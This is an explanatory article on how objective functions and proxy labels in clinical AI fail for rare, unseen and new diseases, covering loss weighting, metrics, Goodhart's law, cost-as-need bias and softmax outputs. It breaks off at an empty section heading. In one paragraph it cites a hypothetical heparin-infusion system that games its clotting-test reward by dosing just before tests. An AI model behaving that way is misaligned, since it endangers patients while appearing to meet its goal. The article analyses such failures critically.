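# Choosing the objective function in clinical AI, and how proxy targets miss rare and new diseases

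## What is an objective function, and where is it chosen in clinical AI?

In machine learning, an objective function is the quantity that training makes as small or as large as possible. For a clinical model, it usually measures how closely the model's answers match diagnoses that doctors have already recorded, or how past patients fared under a treatment. Developers use these measures because a computer can calculate them for thousands of cases at a time. Patients want the right diagnosis and a treatment that suits them, which are much harder to compute. This difference can matter a great deal to someone whose disease is rare or new.

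A seborrhoeic keratosis is a harmless and very common skin growth. If a clinic passes a photograph of one to a model trained only on melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) and nevi (ordinary moles), both of the model's possible answers are wrong. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* reports an experiment in which such a model gave keratoses lower confidence than moles, as it should, but about the same confidence as melanomas. Its confidence therefore did not separate a type of growth absent from its training data from a cancer it had been trained to recognise. Training had succeeded in teaching the model to tell melanomas from moles, but the training set contained no keratoses, so the model was never penalised for errors on them.

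The same thing happens with longer lists. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis using dermoscopy* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analysed a contest in which algorithms were trained on eight skin diagnoses and then tested on images that also included other conditions. The contest had asked entrants to put images of other conditions into a ninth category, but the algorithms classified only 6% of them correctly, compared with 26% for dermatologists. The best 25 algorithms classified 47.1% of these images as malignant.

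### The quantity that training reduces

Developers call the objective a *loss* when training reduces it and a *reward* when training increases it. A diagnostic model normally has a loss. A system that recommends blood thinner doses might have a reward, such as how long a patient's clotting stays within the intended range.

For $n$ training cases, the average loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

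Here $x_i$ is the model's input for case $i$, for instance an X-ray image, and $y_i$ is the *label*, the answer attached to that case. The model $f_\theta$ turns $x_i$ into probabilities for the possible answers, $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the model (often millions), and $\ell$ is the penalty for a single case. Training changes $\theta$ in small steps to reduce $L$. A common penalty in diagnosis is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labelled answer. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability nears 0. Cross-entropy is a *proper loss*, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities.

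This formula includes the label but not the patient's actual disease, so if the label is a billing code, the model learns to predict billing codes. A *proxy target* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the wanted one, and by Goodhart's law it tends to become a worse guide the harder a system optimises it.

Eight invented patients are enough to show the other measures that clinical studies use.

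| Patient | Has the disease | Model's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| B | no | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| C | yes | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| D | no | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| E | no | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| F | no | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| G | no | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| H | no | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The average loss is 0.37. *Prevalence*, the share of a population that has the disease, is 2 in 8. The third column shows the model's estimate of each patient's *posterior probability*, the probability of disease given what the clinic knows about that patient. Someone must still choose a *decision threshold*, the probability above which the clinic acts. At 0.5, the clinic acts on A and B. *Sensitivity*, the share of ill patients above the threshold, is then 1 in 2, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients below it, is 5 in 6. A threshold of 0.35 would also catch C, the other ill patient, without adding a false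 alarm.

The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 12 pairs of one patient with the disease and one without, and the model orders all of them correctly except C and B. The AUC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92, and doesn't depend on the threshold.

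### Five choices in one chest X-ray system

When people say a clinical model has "the wrong objective", they may mean any of five decisions: what the labels record, which diseases the model can output, how heavily each kind of error counts in training, which metric the developers report, and the threshold at which someone acts. Only the first three enter the training loss $L(\theta)$. Fixing one decision seldom fixes another; for example, lowering the threshold won't identify a disease that has no output of its own.

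In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018) compared CheXNeXt, a neural network, with nine radiologists. CheXNeXt is old for the field, but its developers documented all five decisions.

Its training data came from a collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. Software produced the labels by reading the radiology reports and marking each of 14 findings as present or absent. A label of "pneumonia" therefore means that a program found pneumonia in a radiologist's report, not that the patient had a confirmed lung infection. The developers knew that some labels were wrong, so they trained a first set of networks, used them to relabel the images, and trained again. They counted a finding as present if either the original label or the networks marked it present, so relabeling could add findings but not remove them. Performance improved on 11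 findings and worsened on 3. For the final test, they instead used the majority vote of three specialist radiologists, who had no CT scans or laboratory results to check their readings against.

The 14 findings are on the list because doctors see and diagnose them often. A fixed list like this is called a *closed label set*. CheXNeXt gives each finding a separate probability, so all 14 can be low at once, which was not possible with the two-answer skin model. But a patient with an unlisted disease still gets either the listed finding that most resembles it or 14 low probabilities, the same result as for a healthy chest.

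Closed lists are still common. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* reports that a 2026 emergency-department model correctly classified 96 of 100 photographs, but that accuracy applies only to patients with urticaria, shingles or cellulitis, the three diseases in the test. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes another recent system. Its model had only eight outputs, so the developers removed the images from unlisted categories, about a quarter of the contest's 8,238 test images.

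Weights come in because of imbalance. If 1 training image in 100 shows pneumonia, a model can get a low average loss by giving everybody a low probability. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, an earlier pneumonia detector, used a weighted cross-entropy against this:

$$L(X,y) = -w_+\, y \log p(Y{=}1\mid X) \;-\; w_-\,(1-y)\log p(Y{=}0\mid X)$$

The label $y$ is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_+$ is the share of negative images in the training set, and $w_-$ is the share of positive ones. If 1% of the images are positive, each positive image has 99 times the weight of a negative one, so the two classes have equal total weight. The group left out these weights in its 14-disease version of CheXNet, but in CheXNeXt it again used weights based on prevalence.

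The price is that a loss with unequal weights is no longer proper. If $q$ is the true probability, the loss is lowest when the model outputs

$$p = \frac{w_+\,q}{w_+\,q + w_-\,(1-q)}$$

so with the weights above, a patient whose true probability of pneumonia is 10% gets an output of 0.92. Resampling the data has the same effect. As Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, warn, a system that learns from rebalanced data tends to over-diagnose the rare case unless somebody corrects for it.

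None of this distortion need show in the AUC, since the formula leaves the order of the patients unchanged, and the AUC is what the CheXNeXt group chose for its main comparison. On that measure the network did as well as the radiologists on 10 findings, better on 1 and worse on 3. The AUC is also silent about prevalence, on which the meaning of a positive result depends:

$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{positive}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

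where $\pi$ is the prevalence. CheXNeXt found lung masses with a sensitivity of 0.754 and a specificity of 0.911. The developers had built their 420-image test set to include at least 50 cases of each finding by the original labels, or about 12%, and at that prevalence a positive result is right 54% of the time. For a disease that affects 1 person in 2,000, the same sensitivity and specificity would make a positive result right 0.4% of the time.

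The choice of measure may determine whether a model outperforms radiologists. In 2017 the group reported that CheXNet beat the average radiologist at detecting pneumonia, with an F1 score of 0.435 against 0.387. In 2018, when the measure was AUC, CheXNeXt and the radiologists did not differ significantly on pneumonia (0.851 against 0.823). The two studies also used different networks, readers and reference standards, so the measure alone may not explain the change in result.

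F1 returns in the choice of threshold. For each finding, Rajpurkar and colleagues took the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a separate set of images. With $TP$ for true positives, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for missed cases,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

A missed case and a false alarm count the same here. That is defensible for comparing readers' performance, but on the ward it would treat a missed pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as no worse than an unnecessary second look. Challen and colleagues call this fault "insensitivity to impact".

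### Rare, unseen and new diseases

A *rare disease* is one whose prevalence is below a stated threshold, which the European definition sets at 1 person in 2,000. An *unseen disease* is one absent from a model's training labels. A *new disease* is one that medicine has not yet described. Every new disease is unseen, but many unseen diseases are old and common, as the keratosis was.

Papers on machine learning call any small class rare, which blurs the difference between a rare disease and one with few examples in the dataset. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* calls dermatofibroma, a common harmless lump, rare because the contest's training set has so few pictures of it. *AI Techniques of Dermoscopy Image Analysis* lists 239 dermatofibromas and 12,875 moles among 25,331 images. Hiatal hernia is also common in older adults,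 but it was the scarcest of CheXNeXt's 14 labels, and the network reached an AUC of 0.851 on it, compared with 0.985 for the radiologists. How often a disease appears in a dataset depends on who came to the clinic and what somebody chose to photograph or write down. Truly rare diseases will nearly always be scarce in the data, but some common ones are too.

COVID-19 passed through several of these categories within months. At the end of 2019 it was new, and therefore unseen by every existing chest X-ray model. By April 2020, *CovidAID* (Mangal, 2020) had given it its own class, alongside bacterial and viral pneumonia, and had extended CheXNet's weighted loss to several classes. COVID-19 was still unseen by every older model, even after it had become common in the wards.

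More cases or different weights may help with a scarce disease but do nothing for an unseen one. The options for an unseen disease are *novelty detection*, which flags a case as unlike the training cases, and *abstention*, in which the model declines to answer and passes the case to a clinician.

### Wrong objective or wrong generalisation

AI-safety researchers distinguish two ways training can go wrong. In *outer misalignment*, the objective rewards the wrong thing. In *inner misalignment*, the objective is right, but the model learns a rule that fits the training cases and fails on others. The second term comes from work on systems that pursue goals and does not quite fit an image classifier, where a statistician would call the problem poor generalisation.

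As a rough test, the objective is at fault if the failure would remain in a model that had unlimited data and reached the best possible value of its objective on the clinic's own patients. By this test, labels mined from reports are an outer problem, because a perfect learner would reproduce the reports' errors. A closed list of diseases is also an outer problem, because a perfect learner would still have no output for a disease missing from the list. So are treatment rewards that measure the wrong outcome.

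Failures on another hospital's equipment are mostly of the inner kind. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safety challenges of AI in medicine in the era of large language models*, cite a retinal model whose error rate rose from 5.5% on its training data to 46.6% on images from another vendor's device. The model had learned something that held for only one make of scanner, even though its goal was specified correctly. *What is AI?* describes a similar case in dermatology, where a network with a reported AUC of 0.91 correctly diagnosed only 29 of 100 lesions when other researchers tested it on images from a new source. AUC and the share of correct diagnoses are different measures, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but performance almost certainly fell.

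A patient whose disease is not on the model's list is affected by both the objective and poor generalisation. The model can only choose from the list, so its answer must be wrong. Its confidence in that answer is a generalisation problem, because the loss never tested the model on anything like this patient. Steimers and Schneider (2022) explain in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* that a case's distance from the boundary between two answers indicates reliability only where training data are dense, so such confidence is unreliable. Diseases with few training cases also involve both problems. An average over all cases gives them little weight, which is a fault of the objective, and a couple of hundred images may be too few to learn from under any objective.

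Challen and colleagues did much to bring these concerns into medicine by applying to clinical systems a framework that Amodei and colleagues had developed for AI safety in general. In one of their examples, an automatic system for infusing heparin, a blood thinner, is rewarded for good clotting-test results. It could earn the reward by giving a pulse of the drug just before each test, leaving the patient's clotting unstable between tests. In 2019 they considered such reward hacking still theoretical in medicine, but they already had examples of models failing on changed data. Wang and colleagues later listed mis-specified objectives and reward hacking among the alignment problems of medical AI, including language models.

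In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher LaCroix (2022) treats an AI system's objective function as its "values" and divides alignment into a technical part, how to encode values reliably, and a normative part, which values to encode. For example, making a model treat one missed cancer as equal to twenty false alarms is technical work. Better engineering does not answer the normative question of whether twenty is the right number, and patients may well disagree about it.

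## What goes wrong when the training label only stands in for what is wanted?

Giving missed cancers more weight in training helps only if the data show who had cancer. Usually the data show a proxy, such as the opinion of whichever doctor saw the patient first. Developers tend to justify such a label by its correlation with the disease, but the correlation can be real and still not help a small group. If 1 person in 2,000 has a disease, and the label is wrong for everyone who has it but right for everyone else, the label is right for 99.95% of people.

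### Four ways a proxy and its goal come apart

The economist Charles Goodhart stated a version of Goodhart's law in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. The paper's examples involve windmills and school tests, but all four mechanisms have clinical counterparts.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. In the simplest model the measure $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus a random error, so anyone who selects for a high $M$ also selects for a high error. Suppose a clinic invites back the patients with the highest blood pressure at a single visit. Some of them have high blood pressure, some were nervous that day, and the very highest readings tend to come from people who were both. Say that patients' long-run pressures average 130 with a standard deviation of 12, that single readings scatter around each patient's own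 average with a standard deviation of 9, and that both follow a normal distribution. The best estimate of the long-run pressure behind a reading $m$ is then

$$E[G \mid M=m] = 130 + \frac{12^2}{12^2+9^2}\,(m-130)$$

which turns a reading of 170 into about 156. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure escapes this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, suggests that it is the easiest of the four to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Both are right. The formula corrects the average, but it can't tell the clinic which of its patients were merely nervous.

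*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection pushes a measure outside the range in which anyone has studied it. Lowering a diabetic patient's high blood glucose protects the eyes and kidneys, but at low glucose a different process takes over, and a further drop can cause a seizure. A system that learned "lower is better" from patients with high glucose would be badly wrong there. The same failure can also come from a rule that was too simple all along, such as a straight line that fits a curved dose response well enough only over the usual doses.

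*Causal Goodhart* occurs only when someone intervenes. Fever is a sign of infection, but paracetamol lowers a fever without killing any bacteria, so after a dose the patient's temperature is a worse guide to the infection. *Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second party with its own aims. If an insurer pays more for sicker patients, clinics have a reason to record more diagnoses, and a model trained on those records partly learns how clinics bill.

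Noise and extreme values can cause failures in a model that only ranks patients. Causal failures matter more for systems that recommend treatment, because their advice changes the quantities they measure.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure further is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and long tails favour harm. Health spending has a long tail because most patients cost little, and a few cost an enormous amount for reasons that may have little to do with how ill they are, such as the price of one drug.

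### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also be accurate about everything it includes but leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. The state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and a person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value, $b_i$. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and the machine changes the world to maximize that proxy.

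Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

A clinical version of their worked example has four attributes: survival, laboratory results, comfort and independence. Utility is the sum of the four, their squares can add up to at most 100, and none can fall below zero. A patient starts with 2, 2, 6.8 and 6.8, for a total of 17.6. Developers reward a treatment system for survival and laboratory results only. At first the patient gains, and the total reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. A developer who checked the system at this point would find that it worked. But the system's score can still rise, so it continues until survival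 and laboratory results are at 7.1 and comfort and independence are at 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than when the patient started.

The second theorem gives the condition under which such losses have no limit. The condition is that, for every $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, any sufficiently large change in any direction then leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, fully optimising any fixed incomplete proxy brings utility down to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is, provided that an attribute the proxy omits has a low enough minimum. The condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete proxy avoids the loss.

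Several of the assumptions fit a clinic well. Nurses' hours and hospital beds are limited, a drug that lengthens life may reduce comfort, and an attribute the proxy omits can fall as low as permanent disability. The assumption of complete optimisation fits much less well. An X-ray classifier only outputs a number, and a doctor decides what to do. Even a treatment recommender chooses among a few licensed drugs at permitted doses, and a doctor may overrule it. The theorem also assumes that nobody revises the proxy, whereas a hospital can change or withdraw a tool. For most clinical AI, the theorem is therefore more useful as a warning that optimising a proxy can push omitted attributes the wrong way than as a forecast of disaster. The result applies more strongly as systems act with less supervision and over a wider range of options.

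### Cost as a label for need

The best-known clinical case did not involve extreme optimisation. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, the health systems use commercial software to choose who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used tool's scores together with the patients' insurance claims and medical records, data that outside researchers seldom get.

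The health systems wanted to know who would benefit most from the programme, a question about cause and effect. They assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the tool then estimated need by predicting the cost of care. Cost served only as a proxy for need; nobody was trying to trade money against health, as a cost-effectiveness analysis does.

The sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all in primary care at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software computed each score from the previous year's claims. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked family doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues then compared Black and White patients with the same score, who should have been equally ill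 if the score measured need equally well in both groups.

At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. The researchers traced this gap to the training label, which was health care spending. Because access to care is unequal, the health system spends less on a Black patient than on an equally sick White patient, and a model that predicts spending correctly will reproduce that difference. Cost had looked like a good proxy for health by some measures of accuracy.

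Across the whole sample, Black patients had an average of 1.90 active illnesses against 1.20 for White patients, or 58% more, but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Spending per illness was about 29% lower for them, though this is a crude calculation because people with no chronic illness also cost money. Black patients also had nearly twice as many emergency visits (0.35 a year against 0.19) and fewer outpatient visits. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the error in a measure is random, but the error in the cost label depended on race, so averaging would not have removed it.

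The study's most quoted result, that fixing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. According to a research summary by NIHCM, an American health-policy foundation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally healthy. The figure therefore measures the size of the problem, not the effect of retraining a model. The researchers separately explored other predictive algorithms and judged each by how much it reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score. The averages suggest why changing the label should help, since a model trained to predict the number of illnesses has a 58% difference between the groups to learn from, compared with 12% for a model trained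 to predict cost.

The researchers offered other organisations free help in removing such bias. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight of the top American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment. Among researchers, the study became the standard example of a badly chosen label, but later developers have continued to choose labels for convenience.

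### Why a recorded diagnosis is a poor label for disease

A model trained on diagnoses also has this problem, because its label records a disease only if the patient seeks care, a doctor suspects the disease and orders the right test, the test detects it, and somebody enters the right code.

Even the choice of database field can be unclear. The lecture slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (Obermeyer, 2023) give the example of acute coronary syndrome, in which a blockage reduces blood flow to the heart muscle. A physiologist can define the condition easily, but a developer has to pick a variable to represent it, perhaps a raised level of troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) or a particular change on the electrocardiogram, and these do not identify the same set of patients.

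Doctors' choices about testing add a larger distortion. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) found in *Diagnosing Physician Error* that doctors test some patients for heart attack too much and others too little. Their evidence suggests that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical signs such as chest pain. A patient whose heart attack causes nausea but no chest pain is then less likely to be tested, and so less likely to be recorded in the data as having had one.

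*Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024), a working paper on Florida hospitals, reports that doctors miss strokes roughly twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they test Black patients less. A model trained on first-visit diagnoses would count those missed strokes as healthy cases and underestimate Black patients' risk. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) argues that health data are unusual in that both inputs and outcomes are measured with error, so algorithms can reproduce and even magnify existing mistakes. The mistakes could grow if doctors trust the low risk scores and order fewer scans for Black patients, because the next round of data would then record even fewer of their strokes.

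This problem is worst for rare diseases, because doctors seldom suspect them. Fabry disease is a rare inherited disorder that damages the nerves, kidneys and heart. The patient in this table is invented.

| Year | What the patient has | What the record contains | Label for Fabry disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Fabry disease, with burning pain in the hands and feet | Growing pains | 0 |
| 2017 | Fabry disease, with protein in the urine | Kidney disease, cause unknown | 0 |
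| 2021 | Fabry disease, with thickened heart muscle | Heart disease due to high blood pressure | 0 |
| 2024 | Fabry disease | Fabry disease, after a genetic test | 1 |

If developers had collected their data in 2022, it would have recorded this patient as having heart disease due to high blood pressure. The patient would have entered training as a negative case for the actual disease, and the loss would have penalised the model for recognising it.

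The effect on the model's probabilities has a simple form. Let $D=1$ mean that the patient has the disease and $Y=1$ that the record contains the diagnosis, and assume that doctors never diagnose the disease in someone who doesn't have it. Then

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = c(x)\,P(D=1 \mid x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the chance that a patient with the disease and features $x$ has received the diagnosis. A model with a proper loss and plenty of data learns the left-hand side. If $c$ is the same for everyone, say 0.4, every probability comes out at 40% of its true value, but the order of the patients is correct and a lower decision threshold repairs the damage. In practice $c$ varies. Take two patients who each have a 10% chance of Fabry disease. One has the textbook picture, with which doctors diagnose 90% of cases, and the other has an unusual one, with which they diagnose 10%. The model gives the first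 patient 9% and the second 1%. It has learned which cases doctors already find, so it offers least help where doctors most need it.

Testing a model against the same records hides the fault. Among 20,000 patients, a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 2,000 affects 10. If only 4 of them have been diagnosed when the developers collect the data, a model that flags exactly those 10 is scored as raising 6 false alarms, while a model that flags only the 4 diagnosed patients gets a perfect score.

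### Predicting what did happen when the doctor asks what would

In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) argues that even if every label were correct, the model could predict the wrong thing, because clinicians usually want to know what would happen under conditions that the data don't contain.

Tal's main example began in 1995, when Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, worked on models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. His neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. A second program, which learned readable rules from the same data, found that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors explained the likely reason. They knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the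 aggressive treatment brought their death rate below average. The correlation was real, but a hospital that used it to decide on admission would have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that was keeping them alive.

Invented numbers make the gap visible. Let 15% of asthmatic patients die under ordinary care and 5% under intensive care, and let 10% of other patients die under ordinary care, which is all they get. If 90% of the asthmatic patients go to intensive care, their recorded death rate is

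$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 15\% = 6\%$$

The model correctly learns a risk of 6% for asthmatic patients and 10% for the rest. The admitting doctor needs to know the risks if everyone received the same care, which are 15% for asthmatic patients and 10% for the rest.

Tal calls this mismatch *target specification bias*, where the variable in the data differs from the variable as the decision maker would define it. It is separate from recording errors, such as a death that nobody entered, and from faulty diagnostic tests. Tal also separates it from proxy bias, a term he uses only for labels that measure a different kind of thing from the target, such as cost in place of illness. Recorded death and death under equal care are both deaths, so a developer can't fix the mismatch by choosing a different column in the data. More data from the same hospital won't help either, since its doctors will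 go on treating asthmatic patients differently. In diagnosis, the corresponding target is the diagnosis that a patient would receive if everyone with the same symptoms got a timely and accurate work-up. For the patient with Fabry disease, that would have been the correct diagnosis in 2012.

Tal argues that labels are only a measurable approximation to the target, so a model can find the associations in real data and still be inaccurate. Tal adds that other sciences treat such approximations with more care. Physicists define the second by a caesium atom free of all disturbance, which no laboratory can provide. They estimate how far each atomic clock departs from this ideal and include that in its stated uncertainty. Tal wants developers likewise to state what should remain equal in the imagined scenario, estimate how far the data depart from it, and report accuracy with a corresponding margin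 of error.

This account of the problem seems right, but the solution is harder to apply in medicine than in physics. Clock makers can vary the density of the caesium atoms and extrapolate to zero, but a hospital can't withhold intensive care from asthmatic patients to see how many die. Causal inference can estimate the missing quantity from ordinary records, but only under assumptions that can't be fully checked against those records, and Tal accepts that many of them have to come from clinical judgment. In Caruana's case, doctors spotted the rule because one of the programs was readable and they knew how their hospital treated asthma. There may be nobody with that knowledge for a disease that few doctors have seen.

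### Why designers keep a target they know is wrong

Developers often know about these problems. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) found ten papers from January 2023 to June 2024 that met their criteria and described decision-support tools built on the free text of medical records. For each paper, they inferred the ideal target from the stated clinical goal and compared it with the target the developers used. The two differed in three papers, and in all three the developers had acknowledged the problem in print.

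One tool was meant to find depression early in cancer patients, because doctors underdiagnose it. Its training data therefore labelled the very patients the tool was meant to find as "no depression". Its developers tried several substitute labels and judged none good enough for the final model. Another tool was supposed to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by a hospital's official priority criteria, but it learned from past decisions that had not always followed those criteria. A third tool was meant to recommend the best treatment for low back pain. Its data recorded the treatments to which doctors had referred patients, but not whether the treatments had worked.

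In each case the developers started with a dataset and fitted the target to it. Better labels would have taken more time and money than they had. They continued because the project could still meet some other goal, such as faster triage or measuring how much the free text adds to a model's accuracy. Kernahan and colleagues accept that such work can be useful science, but they object to what happens to the original goal and to how the papers summarise the results. The abstract of the back-pain paper talks about suggesting "optimal treatments", although the model had no information about which treatments were optimal.

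Kernahan and colleagues acknowledge that ten papers are too few to show how common the problem is. Their count of three is also a minimum, because they could only catch mismatches that the papers disclosed. They recommend that developers design datasets around the clinical goal and decide beforehand what result would make them stop.

### When a proxy is worth using

These problems don't mean that developers should wait for perfect labels, which don't exist for many clinical goals. Doctors use proxies too, such as troponin levels when they suspect a blocked artery. Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that metrics are useful even though some distortion is unavoidable.

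Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this defence mathematically. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest current sensitivities and values them as the person would, and the machine wastes no resources, then there is a region around the starting state where every gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. In the example with four attributes, survival and laboratory results were the right ones to reward at the start, and the harm came from continuing past the point where all four were equal. The system continues to help if people revise the proxy before it leaves that region. The theorem requires somebody to know what patients currently lack most, which is the kind of thing the care-management software got wrong.

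Philip and Ozkaya's stroke study shows that a careful proxy can also expose errors in existing practice. Later evidence can often reveal a stroke that the first doctor missed. Philip and Ozkaya used this evidence to train a model of stroke risk, then compared doctors' testing decisions with its predictions. Their label is still a proxy and will miss strokes that left no later trace, but it depends much less on what the first doctor suspected.

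Kernahan and colleagues are wary of the argument that a flawed tool is better than nothing, because a tool that only speeds up current practice can entrench the faults of that practice. The argument is stronger when someone has compared the proxy with the real target in a sample of patients, for example by giving a random group the full set of tests whatever their symptoms. A few hundred patients may be enough for a common disease, but a random sample of 500 would contain, on average, only 0.25 cases of a disease that affects 1 person in 2,000.

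## What does a diagnostic model do with a disease it was never taught?

When developers cannot find enough confirmed cases of a disease, they usually leave it off the model's list. The model still produces an output for each patient who comes to the clinic with that disease. That output depends largely on which of two common designs the model's last step uses to turn scores into probabilities.

### Scores that compete

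In the first design, the network reduces an X-ray or a patient's record to a list of numbers, its *features*. It then computes a score for each disease on its list as a weighted sum of those features. Training chooses the weights to separate the listed diseases from one another. Finally, a formula called *softmax* converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

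The division makes the $K$ probabilities add up to 1, so nothing is left over for a disease outside the list.

Suppose a patient has a new virus, and the model knows only influenza, bacterial pneumonia and heart failure. It scores these diseases 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of about 0.84 for influenza, 0.11 for bacterial pneumonia and 0.04 for heart failure.

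Now suppose the scores are -7, -9 and -10, each 10 lower than before. This multiplies every exponential, and therefore their total, by $e^{-10}$. The factor cancels in the division, so the probabilities are again 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A doctor who reads "influenza, 84%" can't tell whether influenza fits the patient well or is only the least bad of three poor fits.

Probability theory gives another way to see the problem. The chance that this patient has influenza is a product of two factors:

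$$P(\text{flu}\mid x) = P(\text{flu}\mid x,\ \text{disease on the list}) \times P(\text{disease on the list}\mid x)$$

Softmax estimates only the first factor. Every training case has a listed disease, so the second factor is always 1 and leaving it out doesn't increase the training loss. For the patient with the new virus, the second factor might be 0.05, which would make the probability of influenza 0.04 instead of 0.84. A proper loss doesn't prevent this error, because it favours the true probabilities for patients like those in the training set, and this patient isn't like them.

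It is tempting to look at the raw scores instead, since -7 seems to reveal a bad fit. But the loss sees only the softmax output, so adding 10 to all the scores leaves it unchanged, and training has little reason to make their general level mean anything. (Some novelty detectors use that level anyway.)

The harm from this kind of error depends on which diseases are on the list. The skin disease contest that Combalia and colleagues analysed had several cancers on its list, and the models classified many unlisted conditions as malignant. A list of mostly harmless conditions would have produced false reassurance instead.

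### Scores that stand alone

Chest X-ray models such as CheXNeXt usually follow the second design, because one patient can have several findings at once. Each probability ignores the other scores:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}}$$

The same two sets of scores now give very different results.

| Scores | Design | Influenza | Bacterial pneumonia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | Softmax | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
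| 3, 1, 0 | Separate | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| -7, -9, -10 | Softmax | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| -7, -9, -10 | Separate | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

The separate design keeps the information that softmax throws away, since three probabilities near zero mean "none of these three diseases". But a screen that lists only positive findings would then be blank, and a busy doctor may well take that to mean the patient is healthy.

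Training data can contain the same ambiguity. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 142,928 training X-rays and 30 labels. An image that showed only findings outside the 30 received a zero for every label, and the organisers warn that all those zeros do not confirm a normal chest. A model could at least learn the difference from their data, because "Normal" was one of the 30 labels and images with only unlisted findings had a zero for it too. Without such a label, a healthy chest and a chest with only an unlisted disease would both have all zeros, so the loss would reward the same output for both.

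If a new disease produces shadows like those of pneumonia, the pneumonia score rises, so the patient gets the nearest known diagnosis under this design too. The model is more likely to output "no disease" when the new disease resembles nothing on the list.

### The CheXseen experiment

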